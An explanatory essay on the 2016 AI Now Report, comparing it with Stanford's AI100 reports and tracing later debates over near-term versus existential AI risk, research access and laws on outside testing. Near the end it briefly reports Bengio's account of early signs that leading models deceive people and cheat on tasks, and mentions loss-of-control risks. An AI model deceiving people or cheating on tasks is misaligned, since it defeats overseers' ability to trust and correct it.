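# The 2016 AI Now Report and its agenda of near-term harms

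## The July 2016 symposium and what its report said

The *AI Now Report*, published on 22 September 2016, is a study of how artificial intelligence (AI) might affect social and economic life over the next ten years. It came out of a symposium of the same name, which the White House and New York University (NYU) held in New York on 7 July. The researchers Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker chaired the symposium. In November 2017 they launched the AI Now Institute, a research center at NYU, according to NYU Tandon's *New Artificial Intelligence Research Institute Launches*.

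The report covers near-term harms, meaning those from AI systems already in use or likely within about ten years, such as a biased hiring decision or a shift schedule that software rewrites overnight. Crawford and colleagues set aside more distant scenarios.

Most of what people called AI in 2016 was machine learning, software that finds patterns in past examples and applies them to new cases. The Obama administration surveyed its uses that October in the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Government doctors at Walter Reed Medical Center were using it to predict complications from severe combat wounds. Traffic systems had cut waiting times and emissions by as much as 25 percent in some places. The administration also saw promise in AI for policing, bail, sentencing and parole, where a wrong prediction can keep someone in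 jail. John Holdren and Megan Smith, who signed the report's cover letter, thought it very unlikely that machines would match the breadth of human intelligence within 20 years.

### The White House workshops

The symposium was the last in a series of public events on AI that the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) organized with universities and associations. Crawford and colleagues count five events, and their footnotes include one at Stanford University, but the AI Now Institute counts four on its page about the symposium.

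Counts of the workshops differ because the White House first announced four and later held five. OSTP announced the four on 3 May 2016, and Darrow (2016) reported the plan that evening in *White House Wants to Discuss the Pros and Cons of Artificial Intelligence*. They were in Seattle on 24 May (law and governance), Washington on 7 June (AI for social good), Pittsburgh on 28 June (safety and control) and New York on 7 July. Stanford joined later, with an event on 23 June during the Global Entrepreneurship Summit in Palo Alto. The National Science and Technology Council's October list has all five. Hager (2016), whose organization, the Computing Community Consortium, had co-hosted the Washington workshop, also gives five in *White House OSTP Report*.

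More than 2,000 people came to the public events in person. The co-hosts also ran separate meetings that government staff attended. In New York, this was a closed, day-long workshop for about 100 experts, who received primers on the topics beforehand and joined a free public evening at NYU's Skirball Center afterward. The topics were social inequality, labor, healthcare and ethics. Robohub's *White House launches public workshops on AI issues* (2016) shows that the May plans also included financial markets, but that theme had been dropped by July.

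OSTP also asked for written comments and received 161. Commenters generally thought that broad regulation of AI research or practice would be inadvisable for the time being, and that agencies should adapt their existing rules. In that climate, the AI Now report recommended research in several places where a later reader might expect it to recommend a law.

### Who wrote the report and who paid

Crawford and Whittaker wrote the report with Madeleine Clare Elish, Solon Barocas, Aaron Plasek and Kadija Ferryman. They drew on the discussions in New York, but their recommendations do not bind the participants or sponsors.

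Both chairs worked for companies with a large stake in the subject. Crawford was a principal researcher at Microsoft and Whittaker had founded Google's Open Research group, according to NYU Law's *NYU's Information Law Institute and White House jointly present symposium* (2016). Crawford also held a research fellowship at NYU, but Microsoft's *Recap* (2016) described Crawford as representing Microsoft at the event. Robohub reported in May that the event had financial support from Whittaker's group, Google Open Research, and from Microsoft Research, part of Crawford's employer.

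Three years later, *The Invention of “Ethical AI”* (2019), a first-person article in The Intercept by a former graduate researcher at the MIT Media Lab, argued that such money matters. According to the article, technology companies promoted academic work on "ethical AI" to head off legal limits on their products. It lists the AI Now Institute among the organizations with industry funding, in its case from Microsoft, Google and DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. The article also sorts the possible responses to a technology by how much they would cost the companies. A government can pass no law and leave ethics voluntary, pass a mild law that calls for technical adjustments, or restrict or ban the technology, which is the response the industry tends to fight.

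By that measure, the AI Now Report falls somewhere in the middle. None of its eight recommendations would ban a use of AI, but several go well beyond voluntary principles. They would change labor rules, give people a way to contest automated decisions, and protect outsiders from legal threats when they test companies' systems. That last change would hardly favor Google. The article's detailed evidence concerns other bodies, chiefly the Media Lab and the Partnership on AI, an industry-founded group. The article is therefore little more than a reason to read the report with its sponsors in mind.

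The AI Now Institute later stopped accepting corporate money, including from the technology industry, which it says it aims "to hold accountable". Since mid-2022 it has operated independently and without corporate donations, and foundations now fund it.

### Inequality

Crawford told the symposium that the underlying questions were who would benefit most from AI systems, who would decide how they work, and who would face the risks. Crawford and colleagues begin their discussion of inequality with the data the systems learn from. They distinguish two kinds of bias that are easily confused.

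One kind is bad measurement. The data give a false picture because somebody collected them carelessly, left people out, or relied on answers that people gave in inconsistent ways. Better collection can often fix this. If a city's telephone survey missed the households without a telephone, the city can survey them in person.

The other kind is an accurate record of an unfair process. The report gives the example of a company that wants software to predict which employees will do well in their careers, and trains it on past promotions in an industry that has systematically promoted men over women. Every promotion in the data really happened, so there are no errors to correct, but the software will still learn to treat signs that a candidate is male as signs of success. Deleting the column for sex may not help much, because other details, such as a gap in employment after a birth, carry some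 of the same information. More data of this sort would only teach the software the same pattern more exactly. Somebody has to decide what a fair promotion would have looked like, and cleaning the data can't settle that political argument.

At the symposium's public evening, Harvard researcher Latanya Sweeney described how a web search for her own name brought up advertisements for sites selling arrest records, although she had never been arrested. She then ran a study and found that such advertisements were significantly more likely to appear with the names of black people than with those of white people. Inverse's *A.I. Policy Is Lagging Way Behind in America* attributes this to Google's system, which gave more weight to advertisements that people clicked, and people clicked these more often after searching for a black-sounding name. The system may have recorded the clicks accurately and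 still reproduced the prejudice of the people clicking.

The White House's own report is weaker on this point, at least in its passage on criminal justice, where the concern is bias "due to deficiencies in the available data". That phrase covers bad measurement but does not clearly cover a complete and correct record of arrests in a city whose police have always stopped one group more than another.

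Crawford and colleagues identify two more sources of inequality. First, the people who build AI are mostly well-paid men with similar technical educations, and their experience shapes which problems they notice. Second, building AI takes data, computing power and training that few people have, so the gains tend to go to people who already have an advantage.

Their argument about insurance is different because the harm comes from accurate predictions. In insurance, people who don't know which of them will be unlucky each pay a little into a pool, which covers those who are. An invented example, ignoring profit and running costs, shows how more precise prediction affects this arrangement. Out of 100 people, ten will each have costs of $10,000 in the coming year, for a total of $100,000. If nobody can tell who the ten are, each of the 100 pays $1,000.

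Now suppose software can identify a group of 20 people that includes the ten. An insurer can offer the other 80 a policy for next to nothing, and they will take it. The remaining 20 must then cover the whole $100,000, at $5,000 each. If the software improves until it identifies exactly the ten, each of them pays $10,000, the full cost of their own misfortune. The total bill stays the same throughout and the software makes no mistakes, but the others no longer share the cost.

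An insurer could not easily keep the old price, because a competitor with the same software would take the customers who cost least to insure. Law can prevent this. By 2016 the United States had already barred insurers from pricing most individual health policies on medical history, so the example applies more strongly to life or disability insurance. But the protection depends on the rule, and each new kind of data raises the question of whether the rule covers it.

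### Labor

Public argument about AI and work in 2016 was mostly about how many jobs would disappear, and the White House's contribution to the symposium had a similar focus. Jason Furman, who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, saw little reason to expect AI to affect the economy very differently from earlier technologies. The extract in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* shows that he did not find this wholly reassuring, because recent technology had brought large benefits while contributing to inequality and to a fall in the share of people in the workforce. He warned that automation could do the same again without the right policies, as the Washington Examiner reported in *Obama adviser warns that robots could worsen inequality* (2016). In the evening, Henry Siu of the University of British Columbia said that the jobs automation had removed from "routine" occupations, whose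 tasks hardly vary, were not coming back.

Crawford and colleagues take this question seriously but look beyond it, because AI can change working conditions without changing the number of jobs. It can change who sets the hours, who bears the risk of a slow day, and whether workers have a manager to complain to.

Scheduling software is the report's clearest example. It uses past sales and similar data to forecast how many customers will come, then sets the number of staff to match. A café's software might forecast a quiet Tuesday and cancel two shifts on Monday night. The owner saves the wages, but the two workers lose a day's pay and may already have paid for a babysitter. Before the software, the owner would probably have borne the cost of a quiet Tuesday. Employment statistics don't show the workers' loss, because both still have jobs.

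Uber, the ride-hailing company, is the other case. It treated its drivers as independent contractors, to whom it owed few of the duties of an employer, but it controlled much of their work remotely. The company set the fares, matched drivers with passengers, raised prices in busy districts to draw drivers there, and used passengers' ratings to decide who could stay on the platform. Drivers were managed through an app instead of by a boss, and they could see little of how the system worked. Labor law that classifies workers as either employees or contractors is hard to apply to this arrangement, because Uber controlled its drivers much as an employer would while legally treating them as contractors.

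The report's term for such software is "AI management systems". The more common name now is algorithmic management, the use of software to assign, schedule, price, monitor or discipline work. Two cases are too few to establish how common it was in 2016, but they show that even a correct forecast of job losses would leave out much of what was happening to people at work.

### Healthcare

Speakers at the symposium had the highest hopes for AI in health. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, described systems that would help diagnose disease and leave doctors more time to work on treatment. Crawford and colleagues share some of this hope, but ask whose data the systems will have learned from. Medical data come from people who take part in studies or see doctors, so they include little about people who cannot afford a doctor or whom researchers seldom recruit. A system can then be accurate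 on average but perform poorly for those patients, and its errors will barely affect the average because the test data also include so few of them.

They also ask how anyone would certify that a medical AI system is competent, and they leave the question open. A doctor passes examinations, works under supervision, and holds a license that can be revoked, but none of these steps carries over neatly to software. One study in the National Science and Technology Council's report shows part of the difficulty. When asked whether images of lymph node cells contained cancer, an AI system was wrong 7.5 percent of the time, a human pathologist 3.5 percent, and the two together 0.5 percent. An examiner who tested the software alone would have failed it for making more than twice as many errors as the pathologist, even though the pair did better than either alone. But a license for the pair would have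 to assume that the next pathologist uses the software as carefully as the one in the study, and that nobody changes the software afterward.

The third worry is privacy. Diagnostic systems need large stores of intimate records, and the more they can infer from those records, the more valuable the records become to others, including insurers. At the public evening, Sweeney responded to Suleyman on this point, saying that in the United States "you do not have control over your own data". Sweeney wanted the technology to succeed and blamed public policy for falling behind it.

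### Ethics

Under ethics, Crawford and colleagues are mostly concerned with how a person can dispute a decision made with software. By 2016, automated decision-making, the use of software to make or steer decisions about people, had reached credit, hiring and criminal justice. When an official turns somebody down, there is usually a file, a stated reason and a more senior official to appeal to. When software produces the score, there may be no record of how it was calculated, or none that the person affected can obtain or a judge could follow. Often the person does not know that software was involved. Without a record, the person has nothing to base an appeal on. Crawford and colleagues call what is missing redress, meaning a way to contest a wrong decision and have it corrected or compensated.

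Better records would help with errors in a system that ought to exist. They do less about the other ethical worry, that people overlook some options when they treat a social problem as a technical one. Software needs a quantity to predict and data to predict it from. Once a court has asked for a score of how likely a defendant is to be arrested again, people naturally ask how accurate the score is, and engineers can make real progress on that. Meanwhile, nobody asks whether the court should jail people before trial at all, or whether help with housing would do more good than a prediction, since the data doesn't include those options.

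A dispute in California two years later closely followed this pattern. A state bill to end cash bail would have expanded the use of risk scores in deciding whom to hold before trial, and the Partnership on AI drafted a statement setting minimum requirements for using them responsibly. According to The Intercept, a Media Lab researcher objected that the draft treated the matter as a technical one "that can therefore be solved with better data sets". A coalition of groups fighting jail expansion rejected the scores altogether, arguing that they would feed past racial profiling back into detention. The Partnership's final version added that many experts thought a score alone could never justify detaining someone without an individual hearing, but this did not address the coalition's objection.

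A fair reply to Crawford and colleagues is that judges without software also make biased decisions, and their reasons can be as hard to inspect as any program's. A technical framing at least produces error rates, though critics can dispute them only if someone outside the system can obtain them. Several of the report's recommendations are meant to make that possible.

### The eight recommendations

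In shortened form, Crawford and colleagues recommend the following:

1. Widen access to what people need to build and use AI, such as data, computing power and training, especially for those who now lack it.
2. Update fair-labor rules to cover AI management systems, and study new approaches to income, education and retraining as automation spreads.
3. Support research on measuring AI systems' accuracy and fairness and on redress for their errors, including notice, ways to contest a decision, and opting out.
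4. Make clear that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the US law against unauthorized access to computers, and the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which forbids breaking technical locks on copyrighted software, do not restrict research into AI accountability.
5. Support research on how to assess the social and economic impact of AI systems in real use, and help government agencies build the methods into their investigations and enforcement.
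6. Design AI systems together with members of the communities they affect.
7. Make the people who develop AI more diverse, in background and in academic discipline.
8. Update the codes of ethics of computing societies and of professions that adopt AI, such as medicine, and teach ethics and civil rights to computer science students.

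## Near-term harms and the AI100 reports, 2016 to 2026

The AI Now Report was the second of two broad studies of AI and society to appear in September 2016. The first came from the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), a Stanford University program that recruits a panel of researchers every five years to judge how AI is advancing and how it affects people. The program grew out of discussions on the long-term future of AI that the computer scientist Eric Horvitz organized in 2008 and 2009. According to AI100, the questions proved too large for one study, so Horvitz proposed a century-long program, which Stanford accepted in 2014.

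Peter Stone of the University of Texas at Austin chaired the first AI100 panel. Its 17 members were mostly computer scientists, with some scholars of law and economics, and a few worked in industry, including at Microsoft Research. Their report, *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016), covers eight parts of life in a typical North American city: transportation, home robots, healthcare, education, low-resource communities, public safety, work and entertainment. The panel looked 15 years back and 15 ahead in each area, and left out military uses.

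### Two reasons to set superintelligence aside

Neither group spent much time on machines that might escape human control, but for different reasons. The AI100 panel found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind", because nobody had built a machine with lasting goals of its own or was likely to soon. Each existing system did one kind of task and took years of specialized work to build. The panel worried more that fear of AI could slow its development or push it into secrecy, which would hinder safety research.

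Crawford and colleagues argued in the AI Now Report that talk of superintelligence drew attention away from systems that were already shifting power between employers and workers, or between courts and defendants. This reason for focusing on near-term harms depends much less on forecasts than the AI100 panel's does. If someone had shown in 2016 that human-level AI was five years away, the panel's reason would no longer have held, but courts would still have been using risk scores that defendants could not contest.

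The two groups also differed over regulation. The AI100 panel did not want "more" or "stricter" rules as a general aim. Its members agreed that regulating AI as a whole would be misguided, since the risks in a car and in a bank have little in common, but they expected particular industries to need new rules. They based their approach on a study of how companies in five countries handled privacy. Detailed rules in Spain and France had led companies to concentrate on avoiding fines. The United States and Germany had set vaguer goals, backed by tough transparency requirements and real enforcement, and companies there had hired privacy staff and talked to outside critics. The study is decent evidence against long checklists, but it supports broad legal duties with penalties, which few American users of AI faced in 2016.

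The panel saw online marketplaces such as TaskRabbit, where people hire others for odd jobs, as a way to lower barriers to work and let more people take part. Crawford and colleagues looked at Uber, a similar business, and saw a new way to control workers. But the panel was bolder about money. It thought most citizens' labor might eventually be worth too little to support a decent life, mentioned a guaranteed basic income, and suggested that everyone should be entitled to a share of the wealth AI produces.

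The two groups also agreed on a good deal. Both worried that the gains would go to people who already had data and computing power, and both asked how anyone could certify a medical AI system. They agreed most closely about the law. One of the panel's three recommendations was to remove obstacles to research on AI's fairness, security, privacy and social effects, and the panel named the same two laws as obstacles that Crawford and colleagues did, the CFAA and the DMCA. For example, the obvious way to test whether a hiring website treats women worse than men is to send in invented applicants who differ only in sex, but this may break the site's terms of use, and on some readings of the CFAA that could be a crime. The panel wanted outsiders to be able to check AI even though it thought AI was changing daily life "almost entirely" for the better.

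The White House report, published in October, described human-level AI as a long way off and concluded that worries about it should have little effect on current policy. It said the best way to prepare for speculative risks was to tackle the milder ones already visible, such as failures of security and privacy, while funding research on the longer term. If this is right, the two kinds of risk call for much of the same work and hardly compete.

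### Crawford and Calo's argument about distraction

Crawford did see a competition, and in a New York Times opinion article that June had described worry about an existential threat from AI as a distraction from problems that already existed. The AI100 panel cite the article, a little oddly, in a footnote to a warning against poorly informed regulation. In October, in the week of the White House report, Crawford and Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, made the case at greater length in *There is a blind spot in AI research*, published in Nature. Calo had sat on the AI100 panel, so the two camps were not entirely separate.

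In their 2016 Nature article "There is a blind spot in AI research", Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo argued that fears about AI's future distract researchers from the risks of systems already in use. Doctors, law firms, lenders and employers were relying on such systems, but there was no agreed method for studying their lasting effects on people. ProPublica, for example, investigated software that judges used to estimate whether a defendant would offend again, and found that it wrongly flagged black defendants as likely to reoffend almost twice as often as white ones.

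Crawford and Calo describe three common responses to such problems, which they consider useful but insufficient, even together. The first, "deploy and comply", means releasing a system, following the law and industry practice, and fixing whatever causes a scandal. Google did this in 2015 after its software labeled a black couple as gorillas. This approach addresses harms only after they have occurred and somebody has noticed them.

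Another response is to build people's values into the design, for example by asking future users in focus groups what they think about privacy. But this usually assumes the system will be built, so it gives people little chance to reject it entirely.

The third response, thought experiments, is the one criticized as a distraction. The most discussed was a superintelligent machine that rules or destroys humanity. Another was the trolley problem, in which a person must choose whether to divert a runaway trolley from five workers toward one. Commentators had adapted it to driverless cars. Crawford and Calo point out that the puzzle offers little help with larger questions, such as how safe a driverless car should be before it goes on the road, or whether the money spent on such cars would do more good in public transport.

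They propose a fourth approach, "social-systems analysis". Researchers would consider a system's effects on everyone involved, at every stage from the first idea to regulation, and would begin with how social conditions shaped the data. Their clearest example is a 2015 study of software that predicted complications from pneumonia. It worked well in general but recommended sending patients with asthma home, although asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. The hospital sent such patients straight to intensive care because of that danger, so they rarely appeared in the records of people who had needed further care. The software therefore treated asthma as a sign of lower risk. If doctors had followed its advice, these patients would have lost the intensive care that had made their risk appear low.

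The example shows that understanding a hospital's data requires knowing how the hospital works. It is weaker evidence of a blind spot, because the computer scientists who ran the study found the fault themselves, using a model they had designed to be readable. A better example is a Chicago police program that used software to identify the people most likely to be involved in a shooting. A study found that the program made those people more likely to be targeted by police but did not reduce crime. Crawford and Calo would ask residents how policing in their neighborhood had shaped the data. They would also ask whether the police used similar software to predict which officers might commit misconduct, a question that testing the original program's accuracy would not raise.

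They offer very little evidence of distraction itself. They observe that hypothetical scenarios had dominated public debate, but they do not count researchers, papers or grants, or show that anyone who worried about superintelligence would otherwise have studied bail or loans. They have a good case that deployed systems needed more study, but the separate claim that fear of the future caused the neglect went untested for years.

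### Survey experiments on the distraction claim

The argument returned with more force in 2023, after ChatGPT made AI familiar to the public. In May of that year, leading AI scientists and company heads signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. A Nature editorial replied in June that people should stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI already posed risks. Some critics added that talk of extinction suited the technology companies.

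In 2024 two political scientists at the University of Zurich ran the first systematic test, a set of three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in all. They reported the results in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). They recruited 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. One group read five news headlines, with short opening texts, about AI as a threat to human existence. A second group read about immediate harms such as bias, and a third about benefits. The control group read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were, and how much they would matter, though not every study asked all three questions.

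People who had just read about extinction mostly didn't care less about immediate harms than the control group did, as they should have if the distraction claim held for the public. The headlines did raise readers' rating of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. In the first study they also raised the rating for immediate harms, by 0.18 points. A smaller rise in the third study disappeared once Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they were testing.

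One result in the second study leaned the other way. Readers of the extinction headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, though the difference narrowly missed significance after the correction. Hoes and Gilardi repeated the question in the larger third study and found a difference of 0.11 points in the opposite direction, well within what chance could produce. In every group of that study, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

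This is good evidence against a simple version of the claim, in which a frightening story pushes ordinary worries out of a reader's mind. It is weaker evidence about slower or less direct effects. Participants answered straight after reading, and they could rate every concern highly, whereas a legislative committee with time for one hearing or a foundation with one grant to award has to choose. The original complaint was also about researchers, whom the experiments did not study. Finally, the control group read nothing, so the experiments could not measure what is lost if a newspaper drops a story about bias to make room for one about extinction.

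The evidence on lawmakers and funders is rougher, because it consists only of what they did. In August 2023, after the statement on extinction, the Ford Foundation made new grants to the Algorithmic Justice League and the Distributed AI Research Institute, both of which work on present harms. President Biden's executive order that October covered bias, privacy, fraud and lost jobs alongside catastrophic risks. But at the international summit that Britain held at Bletchley Park in November, three of the four roundtables on risk dealt with catastrophic misuse, unpredictable advances and loss of control. The fourth covered elections, bias and similar subjects. Nobody knows what lawmakers and funders would have done without the extinction debate. So far there is little evidence that the debate has generally crowded out attention to present harms, though the summit is a fair example of what the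 critics feared.

Fear of extinction may not even hold attention very well. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that concern about AI rises when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. They wanted to mobilize the public, and concluded that campaigns built on existential risk had not done so for long.

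### Whether the risks divide into near and long term

Other writers reject the idea that concerns about different AI dangers compete. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, cites the Zurich result as support for the view that someone who worries about one danger of AI will usually worry more about the others. The 0.18-point rise in the first study fits this view, but the effect is small and did not clearly replicate. Gilardi drew a milder conclusion, telling the University of Zurich that public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or.'"

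A deeper objection is that "near-term" mixes up when a harm might come, how certain it is and how bad it would be. Automated benefits decisions are a present harm, but they could also slowly weaken people's ability to challenge their governments. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes a "decisive" catastrophe, which comes as a single event, from an "accumulative" one, in which many smaller harms wear down a society until it cannot recover. Someone who takes accumulative catastrophe seriously has a long-term reason to work on AI Now's agenda.

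Some experts now also see extreme risks as near-term. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026) reports a late-2025 survey of 272 AI experts, run in three rounds to let them reconsider their judgments. They rated 24 risks, from familiar harms to catastrophes, on the same scales. They expected some of the most severe harms over the next five years to come from AI systems with dangerous capabilities. That period is half the ten-year horizon AI Now used in 2016.

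These points don't fully answer the concern on AI Now's side about who gets to define the problem. In June 2023 Meredith Whittaker, the symposium's co-chair, complained that a ghost story was hijacking attention from what regulation needed to solve. Even if two risks are equally real, policymakers may turn to different people depending on which one they focus on. If the main danger is a future machine that escapes control, the companies building it are the natural experts, and careful testing by them is the natural remedy. But workers are among the experts on the dangers of an employer's scheduling software, and the remedy may be a law the companies dislike.

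### AI Now's later reports

The AI Now Institute's own reports moved from recommending research toward recommending limits on AI's use. The 2017 report first recommended that public agencies in criminal justice, healthcare, welfare and education stop using "black box" systems, whose workings outsiders cannot examine. The 2018 report called for strict rules on facial recognition and for governments to regulate AI by giving more power to the agencies that already oversaw each sector. The AI100 panel had advised similar sector-by-sector oversight in 2016, but had hoped it could stay light.

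By 2025 the institute's main subject was the power of AI companies. In *Artificial Power*, published that June, Kate Brennan, Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West treat artificial general intelligence, AI that could match people across most kinds of work, as a mythology that helps the industry. They argue that its promise attracts money and favorable policy, and makes present harms seem acceptable in exchange. By this reasoning, warnings of extinction also help the companies, because they too rest on the assumption that the companies are about to build something enormously powerful.

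That is a useful warning about motives, but a claim can serve a company's interests and still be true. *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 reply to the Nature editorial, makes a related point in its title, that even a modest probability of very large harm deserves attention. Anyone who wants to dismiss the risk has to argue about that probability, and showing who profits from talk of the risk does not settle it.

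### AI100's third report and general-purpose models

AI100's view changed more than AI Now's did. In 2016, its first panel found no general-purpose AI. Its third panel, which had 12 members and was led by Michael Wooldridge of the University of Oxford, published *AI Goes Mainstream* on 10 November 2026. Wooldridge said that general-purpose AI tools had gone since 2021 "from being a point of speculation to an everyday reality" (quoted in Constantin 2026, *Stanford AI100 report*).

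*AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026) lists the third panel's findings. One is that military AI, which the first panel left out, has become a "transformative force in active conflicts". The panel also counts cybersecurity as a major area of risk, both from people who misuse AI and possibly from powerful systems themselves. It also finds that risks "once seen as pure science fiction" are now emerging, while existing ethical concerns need ever more attention. The panel put both agendas of 2016 in that one sentence and did not rank them.

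Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the International AI Safety Report, had gone into more detail at the start of the year in an interview for Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026). He described concerns that had been "only theoretical until this year", including early signs that some leading models deceive people and cheat on tasks. The first AI100 panel was right that AI was no imminent threat in 2016, but it was too confident in expecting progress without sudden jumps and in doubting that superhuman machines were even possible. It was also too hopeful about cars, predicting that traffic jams would become obsolete by 2030.

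Better foresight, or at least a different bet, was possible at the time. GovAI (2026), an AI governance research organization, recalls that when its founders started it ten years earlier, the most impressive AI systems were "more or less toys" that played Go and Atari games. The founders still worked from the premise that AI would probably transform the world in the coming decades. They described that premise as speculative, and a cautious reader in 2016 had reason to side with AI100. But a group that prepared only for task-specific software would have had little to offer when general models arrived.

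The change most weakens the first panel's argument about regulation. The panel opposed rules for AI as a whole because each application was a separate product with its own risks. Now a hospital, a bank and a school may all use the same model, and a flaw in it can affect all three. The panel saw part of this problem, noting that developers often assemble software from shared components. They thought it was infeasible to hold every supplier to the standard for the most critical uses, but unwise to leave those uses unregulated. This was a technical aside in 2016, but companies that sell general-purpose models are now in the position of those suppliers.

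AI Now's diagnosis has held up better because it applies to general models as well as narrow software. A general model that screens job applicants can still learn from records of unfair promotions, and a rejected applicant still needs someone to appeal to. But the remedy AI Now proposed has become harder to carry out. In 2016, a researcher could study one risk score in one court, with its local records and habits. A general model may be used differently in thousands of workplaces, and its developer may replace it before the study is finished.

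## What became of the recommendations on research and the profession

Four of the AI Now Report's eight recommendations concern research and the computing profession. People have acted on parts of all four, but there is little evidence that the report caused this. Whittaker cited it in testimony to the House Science Committee in 2019, but some of the changes were under way before it came out, and others had more powerful advocates.

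### Access to data and computing power

Crawford and colleagues' first recommendation was to widen access to the resources needed for AI, because they expected the gains to go to whoever already had those resources. The closest thing to what they recommended is the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), a federal program that gives researchers computing time, data and AI models they could not otherwise afford.

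Stanford University did the most to start the National AI Research Resource. Its Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI) worked with 22 universities and lawmakers of both parties during 2020, according to Stanford HAI's *National Research Cloud*. On 1 January 2021 Congress authorized a task force to plan the program. Stanford HAI's *Building a National AI Research Resource* (2021) discloses that the university lobbied for that law.

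By then the AI Now Institute opposed the idea. In October 2021 AI Now Institute and Data & Society (2021), the latter another research institute that studies technology's social effects, sent the task force a comment urging it to recommend against shared computing infrastructure. They argued that only the large technology companies could supply enough computing power for years to come, so a program meant to weaken their control of AI would pay them to extend it and make them harder to regulate. They also objected that the plan assumed AI research needs huge datasets and computers, although lawyers, historians and community groups had done much of the research on AI's harms. They preferred to spend the money on those neglected fields and on scholarships for underrepresented students.

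This is a large change from the 2016 report, which treated wider access as a remedy for inequality. The task force still published its plan in January 2023, asking for $2.6 billion over six years, according to Stanford HAI's *New Report Details Costs and Structure of a National AI Research Resource* (2023). The National Science Foundation (NSF), the main federal funder of university computer science, launched a pilot in January 2024. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute remained skeptical when Marketplace interviewed her that April for *Who benefits from a national AI program?* (2024).

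The pilot reached about 900 research teams and educators across all 50 states in its first two and a half years, according to *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch 2026). That figure shows demand, but not how many of those teams would have found computing time elsewhere or how they used the time they received.

The institute's objection has turned out partly right. The pilot has more than 25 private partners, by NSF's count, including NVIDIA, OpenAI and Microsoft, so it depends on the companies whose power it was supposed to offset. But public money has not simply flowed to them. University supercomputer centers in Texas and California also provide machines and staff. According to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan senators renew their push to codify NAIRR*, the House version of a bill to make NAIRR permanent would fund it with donations from agencies and industry. Donations save taxpayers money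 but create a different kind of dependence, because a team that relies on a company's free computing time has some reason to hesitate before publishing an embarrassing test of that company's model.

The pilot was due to expire in January 2026, but NSF is turning it into a permanent program. On 1 September 2026, the San Diego Supercomputer Center announced a five-year, $35 million award to run the program's operations center. The award pays for coordination, a website and training, so it does not replace the $2.6 billion that the task force wanted for the whole resource.

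Congress has not yet written the program into law. Members first introduced a bill to do so, the CREATE AI Act, in July 2023. The House Science Committee approved the current version by 29 votes to 0 on 25 June 2026, but LegiScan's *CREATE AI Act of 2025* (2025) listed no floor vote as of September. The bill will lapse unless both chambers pass it and the president signs it by the end of December.

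Meanwhile, the concentration that worried Crawford and colleagues has increased. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that companies produce over 90 percent of notable AI models. The five owners rent much of their capacity to others, so owning the chips is not quite the same as controlling AI. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the leading developers together probably used less than half of the world's supply at the end of 2025. Even so, the donated machines shared by 900 teams offset this concentration only slightly.

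### Legal obstacles to outside testing

The reason for the fourth recommendation is that companies seldom publish evidence that their own systems discriminate. Outsiders therefore have to look for it, and the two laws that AI100's first panel also named could make that search a crime.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) punishes anyone who enters a computer without authorization or who "exceeds authorized access" to obtain information. It also lets companies sue. A prosecutor could argue that a researcher exceeds authorized access by submitting fictitious applicants to a hiring site in violation of its terms of use.

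The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) can restrict researchers who need to look inside a program. Suppose a company sells courts a risk score and encrypts the code. A researcher who breaks the encryption to find out how the score treats old arrests can violate the DMCA without making a pirated copy, because the law forbids breaking the encryption itself. Every three years the Librarian of Congress, advised by the Copyright Office, can exempt particular kinds of work from this ban.

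The main challenge to the CFAA began before the AI Now symposium, on 29 June 2016, when the American Civil Liberties Union sued the government on behalf of several researchers and a news publisher. Two of the researchers, Alan Mislove and Christo Wilson, planned to post false job-seeker profiles and job openings to see whether hiring sites ranked people differently by race or sex. In March 2020, a federal judge in Washington ruled in the case, by then called *Sandvig v. Barr*, that merely violating a website's terms of use is not a crime under the CFAA. He then dismissed the suit as moot because the researchers' plans were legal. The ruling favored the researchers, but other courts did not have to follow it.

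The Supreme Court took up the same phrase a year later in *Van Buren v. United States*. A police sergeant in Georgia had used his work login to look up a license plate for money. In June 2021 the Court ruled by six votes to three that he had not exceeded authorized access, since he was entitled to use the database and the law did not cover his improper reasons for using it. Liability under the CFAA therefore depends on whether a given part of a computer is open to the person using it. The decision helps researchers a good deal, because a site that lets anyone register is open to them. But in a footnote the Court declined to decide whether a contract can close off access, or only a technical barrier such as a password.

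In May 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. Testing a system for racial bias is not obviously security research, since a hacker could not exploit the bias. But under the same policy, creating fictional accounts on hiring, housing or rental websites is not enough by itself to justify federal charges, and Mislove and Wilson had planned to do almost exactly that. A later attorney general can withdraw the policy, and it does not stop companies from suing.

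There has been less progress on the DMCA. Researchers asked for an exemption to study bias and other harmful behavior in generative AI. The Copyright Office advised against it in October 2024, and the Librarian of Congress agreed. The Office accepted that the research was valuable, but found that the obstacles the researchers described came mostly from companies' terms of use and account bans, which an exemption would not remove. The next round of exemptions is due in October 2027.

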